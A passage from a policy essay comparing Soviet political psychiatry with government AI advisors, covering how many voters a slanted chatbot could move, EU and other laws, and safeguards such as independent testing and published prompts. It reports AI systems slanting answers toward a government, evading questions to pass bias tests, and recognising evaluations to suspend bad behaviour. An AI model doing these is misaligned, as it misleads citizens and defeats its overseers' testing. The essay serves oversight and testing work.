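The lack of identifiable victims, however, makes a slant harder to fight. The campaign against Soviet psychiatry relied on naming individual victims. The American delegation could ask to see 37 particular people, examine them and say which were healthy. If an AI advisor slightly nudged a million people, investigators would have nobody to examine, because no individual could know whether they would have thought differently without it.

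### How many people a slant could move

Suppose AI for All steered its users on one yes-or-no question, such as whether to support a pension reform. The number of people it would sway is roughly the number of users, multiplied by the share who discuss the question with the advisor, the effect on their choice, and the share of that effect that lasts until they choose.

The low case assumes that the three companies reach five million monthly users in total, and the high case assumes that each meets its own target of five million and that no one uses more than one service.

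No data exist on how many South Koreans will discuss politics with the service, so the shares used here come from other countries. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026, 15% of chatbot users were asking chatbots about the coming elections, and 40% of those wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026)). Multiplying the two gives the low case, 6% of chatbot users. A University of Strathclyde study found a similar share, 7%, using a chatbot to help decide their vote in Scotland's 2026 election, but that is a share of all people in the study, including those who never use chatbots. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the high case, 32%, which is the share of British chatbot users who researched politics with one around the 2024 general election. That is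 generous, since researching politics in general is much more common than asking about one reform.

The size of the effect is the hardest number to choose. Most experiments measured movement on a 100-point scale, where a ten-point shift does not mean that ten people in a hundred change sides. Signing a petition is a yes-or-no act, so the high case uses the 12.8-point effect from Hackenburg and colleagues' first petition experiment. Their second experiment found an effect of 19.7 points, but most of its chatbots used techniques for pushing people to act, which would be hard to combine with a slant that nobody notices. The low case is one point, because a commentary on the American election experiments put the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice below that.

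The high case assumes that 42% of the persuasive effect lasts, the share that remained after one month in an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, so it applies only if people choose soon after the conversation. The low case assumes 14%, the share that remained after about ten months in their later comparison with expert persuaders. Both figures describe opinions, and the calculation assumes that the effect on choices fades at the same rate.

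| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 5,000,000 | 15,000,000 |
| Share who discuss the matter | 6% | 32% |
| Effect on a yes-or-no choice | 1 point | 12.8 points |
| Share that lasts | 14% | 42% |
| People moved | 420 | about 258,000 |

The high result is about 600 times the low one, and uncertainty about the effect size accounts for more of that gap than any other number. A few hundred people would not change a national decision, but a quarter of a million could, since about 247,000 votes separated the two leading candidates in South Korea's 2022 presidential election. If the advisor mainly got existing supporters to act, as the chatbots in the petition experiments did, many of these people would not have changed their minds.

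The calculation also assumes that the advisor tilts every relevant conversation the same way, that nobody notices and that no rival message reaches its users, all of which push both results up. It counts only one conversation per person. The results are a range of what is conceivable, and there is no evidence that anyone plans to use AI for All this way.

Even in the high case, about 95% of the people who discussed the reform would make the same choice they would have made anyway. Researchers could use a controlled experiment to estimate how many people chose differently, but they could not identify them. Soviet abuse did enormous harm to identifiable people, while a slanted advisor would do very little harm to each of a much larger number and would mostly harm the vote or consultation they took part in.

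### Governments already persuade

State broadcasters and public health campaigns persuade citizens every day, and few people object to a poster about measles. They also reach more people than chatbots do. In a survey of 2,499 British adults, 54% had got political information from television in the previous four weeks, compared with 9% from AI chatbots (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025)). Chen and colleagues found that chatbots and campaign videos worked about equally well.

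The objection is right that government persuasion can be legitimate and that a chatbot has no special power over its users. But everyone sees the same government poster, so a rival party can answer it, a newspaper can mock it, and a doctor who thinks it is wrong can say so in public. A chatbot answers each person privately, in reply to a question asked in good faith. If the health ministry's chatbot told anxious parents one thing about a vaccine and confident parents another, no outsider would see both replies. The objection fully covers a chatbot that openly says "the ministry recommends this, for these reasons", because the poster does the same.

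### Correcting false beliefs does good

Chatbots can leave people better informed. The British study that included the survey found that they raised political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave California voters either a chatbot that drew on the state's official voter guide or an ordinary digital version of the guide, and reported improvements among those with the chatbot. California's guide prints arguments for and against each measure, which a ministry's website seldom does.

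The best example supporting the objection is America.gov. On its first day, the government's chatbot corrected false beliefs that the head of that government had spread. An advisor that did this reliably would be very valuable to the public, and a rule that kept all government advisors away from disputed facts would forbid it.

The difficulty is who decides which beliefs need correcting. Soviet psychiatrists also thought they were treating false beliefs, and the doctor who diagnosed a reform delusion could not imagine being wrong about either socialism or the patient. An expert's good intentions and confidence therefore don't show whether a correction is accurate or only enforces the official view. A better sign is whether the advisor also corrects beliefs that suit the government. America.gov still did this on 30 September, when it told users that official price data did not support Trump's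 claim of the "worst inflation" ever under Joe Biden. By then it had stopped correcting such beliefs about the election, at least for some users and for some hours.

### Private chatbots may be the greater risk

For now this is probably true. Private chatbots have far more users than any government advisor, and their errors about elections are well documented. The British think tank Demos tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election. It found a wrong election date, wrong information about voter identification, an invented candidate and an invented expenses scandal, as Local Government Lawyer reports. In Demos's polling, a fifth of British adults said they had used an AI chatbot or AI search for that May's elections. ISD (2026), an organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, also found outdated, unclear and inaccurate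 answers about American elections from the leading chatbots. These were mistakes rather than a slant, but mistakes like a wrong election date can still make people miss their chance to vote.

Influence can also be deliberate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the most persuasive models could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Private interests have also misused psychiatry. According to van Voren, people in democracies who exposed illegal practices by major corporations have suffered political misuse of psychiatry.

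A government advisor still carries risks. A company that slants its chatbot faces regulators, courts and competitors. When the state slants its own advisor, the regulator, the police and the office that pays the person's benefit all belong to that same state. The choice between public and private is also less clear than the objection suggests. America.gov runs on Gemini and Grok, so a bias in either company's model can reach citizens under the government's name. People who dislike both options can still gain from having both, since comparing a public advisor with several private ones makes it easier to notice when one gives a strange answer.

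### The comparison that survives

Political psychiatry and government AI advisors are comparable as expert services that a state provides. When a government supplies the expert, sets the expert's terms of work and has an interest in the answers, the service can come to favour the government even if most of the people who run it are honest. Each answer may look reasonable, as each Soviet diagnosis did to the doctors who signed it, and the bias appears only when an outsider compares many cases by a standard that the government did not choose. AI advisors are not a new form of punitive psychiatry, however, because they cannot detain or drug anyone, they do not treat a complaint as a symptom, and their users have alternatives.

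The Soviet record shows that political abuse can continue for decades inside a profession. The studies of Chinese models show that a language model can already acquire a slant towards a government without anyone ordering it. The refusals on America.gov come closest to showing that a government has narrowed its own public advisor for political reasons, but their cause is still unknown. The present differences depend on people being able to stop using the advisor and ask someone else. The comparison would therefore become much closer in a country that made its advisor the only practical way to claim a benefit, opened the advisor's records to the police or blocked foreign alternatives.

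## Safeguards for government AI advisors, judged by the record

The safeguards in Soviet law protected almost nobody in political cases, because officials controlled how they worked. Safeguards for a government AI advisor will likewise do little unless people outside the government can use them against the government's wishes. Several laws already limit how a state may influence its citizens, though lawmakers and judges wrote most of them with posters and broadcasts in mind.

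### The European ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulative AI since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies only if someone supplies or uses the system in the EU and the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

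The ban applies to a state's own AI advisor. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding, count public authorities among the providers and users of AI who must obey it. The ban does not require intent, so it can cover a model that picked up manipulative techniques from its training data. It may also cover true statements, because the guidelines draw on consumer law, where the EU's highest court has held that accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. Systems that serve only defence or national security are exempt, but a service that also explains pensions would not be.

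Most political steering would still escape, because of the harm condition. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and mention damage to society mainly as a possible addition to these. A regulator could act if an advisor talked a widow out of claiming a benefit she is owed, because she would lose money. But if it nudged her towards supporting the government's pension reform, she would suffer no harm on that list. A regulator may consider how many people a system affects, but the effect on each person must still be material, and a slight slant would not have a material effect on any one of them.

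According to the act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, the ban should not affect medical practices, such as the psychological treatment of a mental disease, that follow the applicable law and medical standards, for example with the explicit consent of patients or their legal representatives. This exception is reasonable, since a therapist may need to influence a patient in ways that would be sinister in an advertisement. But its safety depends on how the standards are set and how consent is obtained. Soviet psychiatrists also followed their country's law and medical standards, and in China Wang Wanxing's wife signed papers saying he was ill after officials had pressed her.

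In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The guidelines place it outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Few people would object to this for smoking, but the same reasoning could excuse hidden influence on any belief that officials classed as unhealthy.

Anyone can complain to a national authority about a banned system, and fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement about a year after the bans took effect, and the power to enforce them was spread among many bodies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to the most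 advanced models, but the unit that evaluates them has 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Other limits on government persuasion

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to public bodies as well as companies, so it covers AI for All. Providers must tell users they are dealing with generative AI. The act classes AI that helps decide who qualifies for a public service as high-impact and requires risk management, explanations and human supervision for it. An agent that checks whether someone can claim a benefit would probably count. But the act bans no practices outright and has no rule about slanted answers. The notice to users would not help much against these either, since telling people they were talking to an AI made no difference to how persuasive it was in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The maximum fine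 is 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars.

Since the early 1950s, the US Congress has forbidden agencies to spend money on publicity or propaganda it has not authorised. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, applies the rule to messages that glorify an agency, serve a purely partisan purpose or conceal that the government is their source. In 2005 it found that the Department of Education had broken the rule by paying a commentator, Armstrong Williams, to promote its school reforms without telling audiences about the payment. The rule covers America.gov because the government pays for it. But users know the chatbot is the government's, and agencies may argue for their own policies, so a slanted answer would break the rule only if it was plainly partisan. The Government Accountability Office also cannot force an agency to comply.

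The German Constitutional Court set a stricter limit in 1977. Before the 1976 election, the governing coalition had used public money for advertisements and brochures praising its record, and the opposition Christian Democrats sued. The court held that a government may, and even should, explain its policies, but that it must not campaign for the parties that form it and must show more restraint as an election approaches. In 2018 the court found that an education minister had broken the duty of neutrality by attacking a party in a press release on the ministry's website. A German government's chatbot would therefore very probably fall under the same duty. But the duty protects parties' equal chances, so it would help much less against a slant on a subject that doesn't divide the parties.

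Freedom of thought is the broadest of these protections. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does not let states restrict it even in an emergency. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, argued that freedom of thought includes freedom from the impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. The Covenant binds states, so it covers a government's own AI advisor, but courts have hardly begun to define when persuasion becomes impermissible. The Soviet Union ratified the Covenant in 1973 and went on confining dissidents. Its citizens could not complain to the UN committee that monitors the Covenant until 1991, the year the state dissolved.

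### A ranking of practical safeguards

These laws mostly let someone object after a slant has been discovered, so other measures have to reveal it or limit its effects. The table ranks seven such measures by how well the history of psychiatric abuse and newer evidence on chatbots support them. It gives more weight to what exposed or ended abuse than to what made abuse easier. The order is a judgement, since no government has tried most of these measures on an AI advisor.

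| Rank | Safeguard | Counterpart in psychiatry | Support | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside testers who choose their own questions and publish without delay | The American delegation of 1989 | Strong | They find only what they think to test |
| 2 | Published instructions with a log of changes | Secret expert reports | Fairly strong | It leaves out training |
| 3 | Several independent providers | One school's monopoly | Moderate | Models tend to agree with one another |
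| 4 | No transfer of conversations to the police | The psychiatric register | Moderate | Police may miss a real threat |
| 5 | A ban on treating political opinion as a sign of illness or risk | "Reform delusions" | Mixed | Officials can find another ground |
| 6 | A public archive of users' conversations | The Working Commission | Mixed | Privacy, and an unrepresentative sample |
| 7 | Protection for staff who refuse or report | Gluzman and Koryagin | Weak | Sincere staff have nothing to report |

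### Outside testers

The two foreign visits to Soviet psychiatry come close to an experiment on whether it matters who chooses the patients to be examined. In 1973 the Soviet hosts chose the patient, and the visitors learned little. When the Americans chose the patients in 1989, hospitals discharged about half of them before the visit ended.

The second visit also shows why testers should control publication. The Americans had promised silence, which left Soviet officials free to describe the findings as they liked. According to Human Rights Watch, the officials promised to publish the report in Russian but did not, and spoke of only "slight differences in diagnostics". A contract for testing an AI advisor should therefore fix the publication date in advance and bar the ministry from changing it.

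Testers of an AI advisor should use ordinary accounts and give no notice, since an operator could otherwise prepare for the test. A model may change its behaviour during a test even without the operator's involvement. The Commission's guidelines describe a system that learns to recognise an evaluation and suspends its bad behaviour until the evaluation is over. The tests also have to run often, because an advisor's answers can change within a day, as America.gov's answer about the 2020 election did.

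Testing government AI advisors mainly requires money over many years. In 1990 Human Rights Watch feared that the World Psychiatric Association's follow-up inspection of the Soviet Union might be hasty and short of funds. A parliament could protect testers from a similar shortage by fixing their budget for several years, so that a ministry could not cut it after an awkward report.

### How testers measure even-handedness

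Testers need a way to tell whether an AI advisor's answer on a topic such as pensions is slanted. In 2025, two leading AI companies published methods for this.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question about the American border is about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, whereas a charged conservative version includes the claim that the country is being invaded. Another model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the answering model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

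Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models were close to objective on neutral questions and moderately biased on charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions biased them more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. The rate among political replies could be much higher, because most replies have nothing to do with politics. If politics makes up 3 to 4% of use, as *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* found, and all the biased replies are about politics, up to about one political reply in 300 could be biased.

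Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests a model with pairs of requests, such as making the case for the Democrats' health policy and then for the Republicans'. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A grading model checks whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge the opposing view and whether the model refused. A model that wrote three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

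On the main measure in Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced these, but others can still use the method because Anthropic released the questions and grading instructions. There is good reason for someone else to run the test, because Anthropic was comparing its own product with its rivals' while, as Fortune (2025) noted, the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI".

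In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured the probability that ten language models assigned to texts from different political parties, using three datasets covering 37 languages. The models assigned lower probabilities to texts from far-right and nationalist parties than to those from social democrats. Post-training hardly changed this, so the difference seems to come from the text the models were first trained on. A ministry that adjusts only the system prompt may leave such a lean in place.

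Another approach is to ask users. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in models' answers on contentious topics. Such perceptions are a poor guide to an answer's accuracy, but they affect whether people trust an advisor.

### Where the tests fail

Both companies' tests use a model as the grader. Anthropic's grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the replies they both graded, while human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time. Agreement between models is useful, but two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of evasion in Chinese models' answers, so an advisor could pass such a test by politely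 evading the question.

*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, checked its grader more thoroughly. The researchers had a second model from another company rescore every pair of answers, hid the countries' names in some of them, and asked two people to judge 50 pairs without seeing the models' scores. The main conclusions held up.

A model's apparent politics also depend on the kind of question it is asked. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates fill in, and all of them came out left of the parliament's centre. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused so often that its votes were unusable. The others mostly voted closest to centrist parties, and a model's position on the questionnaire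 did not predict its votes.

Grok voted no in 94% of the referendums and Mistral in 83%, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. A test of balance between left and right would not detect this pattern, yet an advisor that usually opposes change could help preserve the status quo in every referendum.

A model's political answers can also depend on the language of the question. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, put the 62 statements of a popular political test to five models in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models swapped order between English and another language, though some of these models were close together to begin with. The general pattern held up under fresh translations, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts changed with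 the wording. Barmettler found that some models gave the same vote in all four Swiss national languages 98% of the time and others only about half the time. A country with several official languages therefore has to test its advisor in each of them.

Neither company's test closely resembles how people would use a government advisor. Anthropic's test mainly covers American politics and grades a single reply to a short request. OpenAI's test began with American English and leaves out web search, although the documents an advisor retrieves are among the easiest things for a ministry to slant.

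Balance between two sides is also the wrong standard when one side is mistaken about the facts. An advisor would look even-handed if it defended the false claim that Donald Trump won the 2020 election as thoroughly as the true result. A government may also want to protect its record on matters that have little to do with left and right, such as a failed vaccination campaign or a minister's expenses.

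For a government advisor, testers should add pairs of questions that differ only in who is responsible. They could ask about a hospital scandal under the present government and an identical one under its predecessor, or attribute the same pension plan first to the ministry and then to the opposition. Liu and colleagues used this method when they changed the setting of a petition from a Canadian city to a Chinese one. For settled facts, testers need an answer key that the government did not write.

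### Published instructions

Foreign psychiatrists could not properly judge the Soviet diagnoses of dissidents until Vladimir Bukovsky smuggled out the expert reports in 1971. To judge a government AI advisor, outsiders would similarly need its system prompt, its content filters, the list of sources it retrieves from and the contract with its supplier. A log should record each change to these, with the date, the reason and the official who approved it.

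These papers are needed even when the underlying model scores well, because Anthropic found that system prompts can appreciably change how even-handed a model is. Anthropic's even-handedness standards for its own chatbot do not apply to customers who build services on its models, although a general usage policy does. A ministry could therefore buy a model that had scored 95% and instruct it to behave quite differently.

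There is some evidence that disclosure protects users directly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot lost about half its effect when people saw its instructions beforehand. Few users of a real service would read a long prompt, so most of the benefit would have to come from journalists and opposition parties reading it.

The published instructions must also be the ones in use, which was not always the case with Grok. Software could publish each version automatically when it takes effect, and an independent body could keep the log. Publication can also help people get round the filters, so a government might have to show the anti-fraud rules of an advisor that handles benefit claims only to an auditor. Publishing instructions also does nothing about a slant that a model acquired in training, because no instruction produced it.

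### A choice of advisors

Andrei Snezhnevsky's school had a monopoly on official Soviet psychiatry, so patients could not see an independent doctor within that system. People who use a chatbot can consult a rival one. But monopoly does not fully explain abuse. Chinese psychiatrists committed it using an ordinary diagnosis, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence obtained false diagnoses in a country with many independent doctors.

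Having several providers helps only if their answers can differ. On the Swiss questionnaire, Barmettler found that leading models from 19 families agreed with one another more than politicians of the same party did (92.3% against 88.6%). Neither country of origin nor open release made a clear difference to a model's position. People who consulted three advisors might therefore get much the same answer from each. Real independence would require different models, separate lists of sources and money that does not come from one ministry, which South Korea's three groups lack.

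Ghosh and colleagues propose a simpler substitute, an interface that shows several personas with different perspectives side by side. This could remind people that a question has more than one answer. But the same model usually writes all the personas, and a government that ran the service would choose them. The personas would therefore not provide an independent second opinion, just as the Serbsky Institute could not have provided one on its own diagnoses.

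Running several services costs more than running one, and a country with a small language may struggle to support even one good model. A government could reduce the cost by letting people send a question from its advisor to a commercial rival with one click, but it would have to avoid listing only the rivals it liked.

### Keeping conversations from the police

The Soviet psychiatric register, which was known to the police, harmed patients long after they left hospital. According to Human Rights Watch, when controls on speech loosened after 1987, many people on the register joined the petitioners who came to Moscow for redress. In China, too, an earlier psychiatric record makes it easier to commit a petitioner again. These cases show the harm that shared records can do, but no country in the historical record offers a good test of keeping records separate.

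Police should have access to conversations with an AI advisor only if a judge approves a request about a named person and a serious crime. The operator should publish the number of requests each year. Better still, it could avoid storing names with conversations, so that there would be no record linking the two for police to demand.

This conflicts with other needs. An agent that applies for benefits has to identify its user, and people need a record of what it told them if they want compensation for a mistake. South Korea's ministry has considered giving users access to their own records, and keeping those records on the user's phone would serve both purposes.

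A more serious objection is that someone planning an attack might tell a chatbot. A narrow exception for immediate threats to life would cover the clearest cases. It would miss some, but more information does not always help. Before the Southport attack, Prevent staff had three referrals about the attacker and still closed his case too early.

### Opinions as signs of illness or risk

An advisor that remembers its users could mark some of them as unstable or at risk of extremism. The UN principles of 1991 and Russia's 1992 law both forbid psychiatrists to diagnose illness from political disagreement, with mixed results. Russian doctors now rarely invent an illness, but investigators still send critics for examination, and an old medical record can be used against them even though their opinions no longer count as evidence of illness.

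One weakness of the Russian law is that it forbids a diagnosis based solely on disagreement with accepted values, so a doctor needs just one other reason to make it. The EU's AI Act has the same gap, because it bans predicting that a person will commit a crime only when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The act also bans systems that deduce political opinions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, but this ban doesn't cover what a person types to a chatbot. Its ban on social scoring is more useful here, because it would stop an agency from refusing someone a benefit over views expressed in an unrelated conversation.

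A stronger rule would give lawful political opinions no weight in any judgement about a user's health or dangerousness. The Soviet experience suggests changing the legal consequences of dissent as well, since the repeal of the article on slandering the state probably did more for dissidents than the new psychiatric statute.

Disturbed people also talk about politics. Suppose a man tells an advisor that the secret police have hidden microphones in his teeth and that he has not slept for a week. The advisor should suggest that he see a doctor because of the sleeplessness and the belief about his teeth. If he says only that the president should resign, the advisor should discuss that opinion with him. Most conversations will be less clear, and a strict rule against treating political opinions as symptoms will sometimes make an advisor slow to notice that someone needs help.

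### An archive of conversations and staff who speak up

The Working Commission of 1977 to 1981 compiled scattered cases into a public record and asked officials to correct any mistakes in it. An archive of conversations donated by users could do the same for government AI advisors. It would help most in revealing differences in what an advisor tells different users, which no user can see alone. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that people who use a service in one language do not see what it tells speakers of another, so they cannot protest against the difference or leave because of it.

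But the Commission did not end the practice, and later lists of inmates had limits too. The dissident Alexander Podrabinek used the accounts of former inmates to compile the names of six men in a clinic in Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The health ministry's chief psychiatrist replied that a thorough check had found "no fighters for justice", and Moscow activists then reported that the men had gone to an unknown destination. In August 1989 intruders searched an apartment belonging to the Independent Psychiatric Association. They left the valuables and took the group's drafts for the congress in Athens.

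An archive of donated transcripts should sit outside the government, perhaps in a university library, with copies abroad. Donors would have to remove private details, and the service could attach a digital signature to each transcript so that nobody could forge one. Donors will tend to be people who are already suspicious, so the archive can show that a slanted answer happened, but outside testers would have to measure how often.

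The Soviet Union imprisoned the psychiatrists Semyon Gluzman and Anatoly Koryagin for reporting that political patients were healthy. It never protected such doctors, so the record shows the harm done without protection, but not how well protection would work. It does show that staff can help expose abuse. At the Athens congress, Gluzman cited testimony from junior psychiatrists as proof that the abuse was systematic. Staff in the special hospitals even had a term, "wall therapy", for confining political patients without treating them.

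The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which would not cover an unfair answer about pensions. An engineer who refuses to write a slanted instruction also has no professional association to appeal to that is comparable to the one psychiatrists have. Psychiatric News reports that Richard Bonnie sees the American Psychiatric Association's stand against taking part in interrogations as a legacy of its fight with the Soviet psychiatric profession.

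If an engineer refuses to slant the advisor, the work may just pass to someone else, as when the Chinese police brought in an outside psychiatrist for Mr Li. Reporting is more useful, especially if the log of changes lets a journalist confirm what the engineer describes. Staff can also be mistaken, or leak private conversations along with the evidence. Protecting staff who refuse or report does not help when they mistake a slant for neutrality, as most Soviet psychiatrists apparently did, because they see nothing to report.
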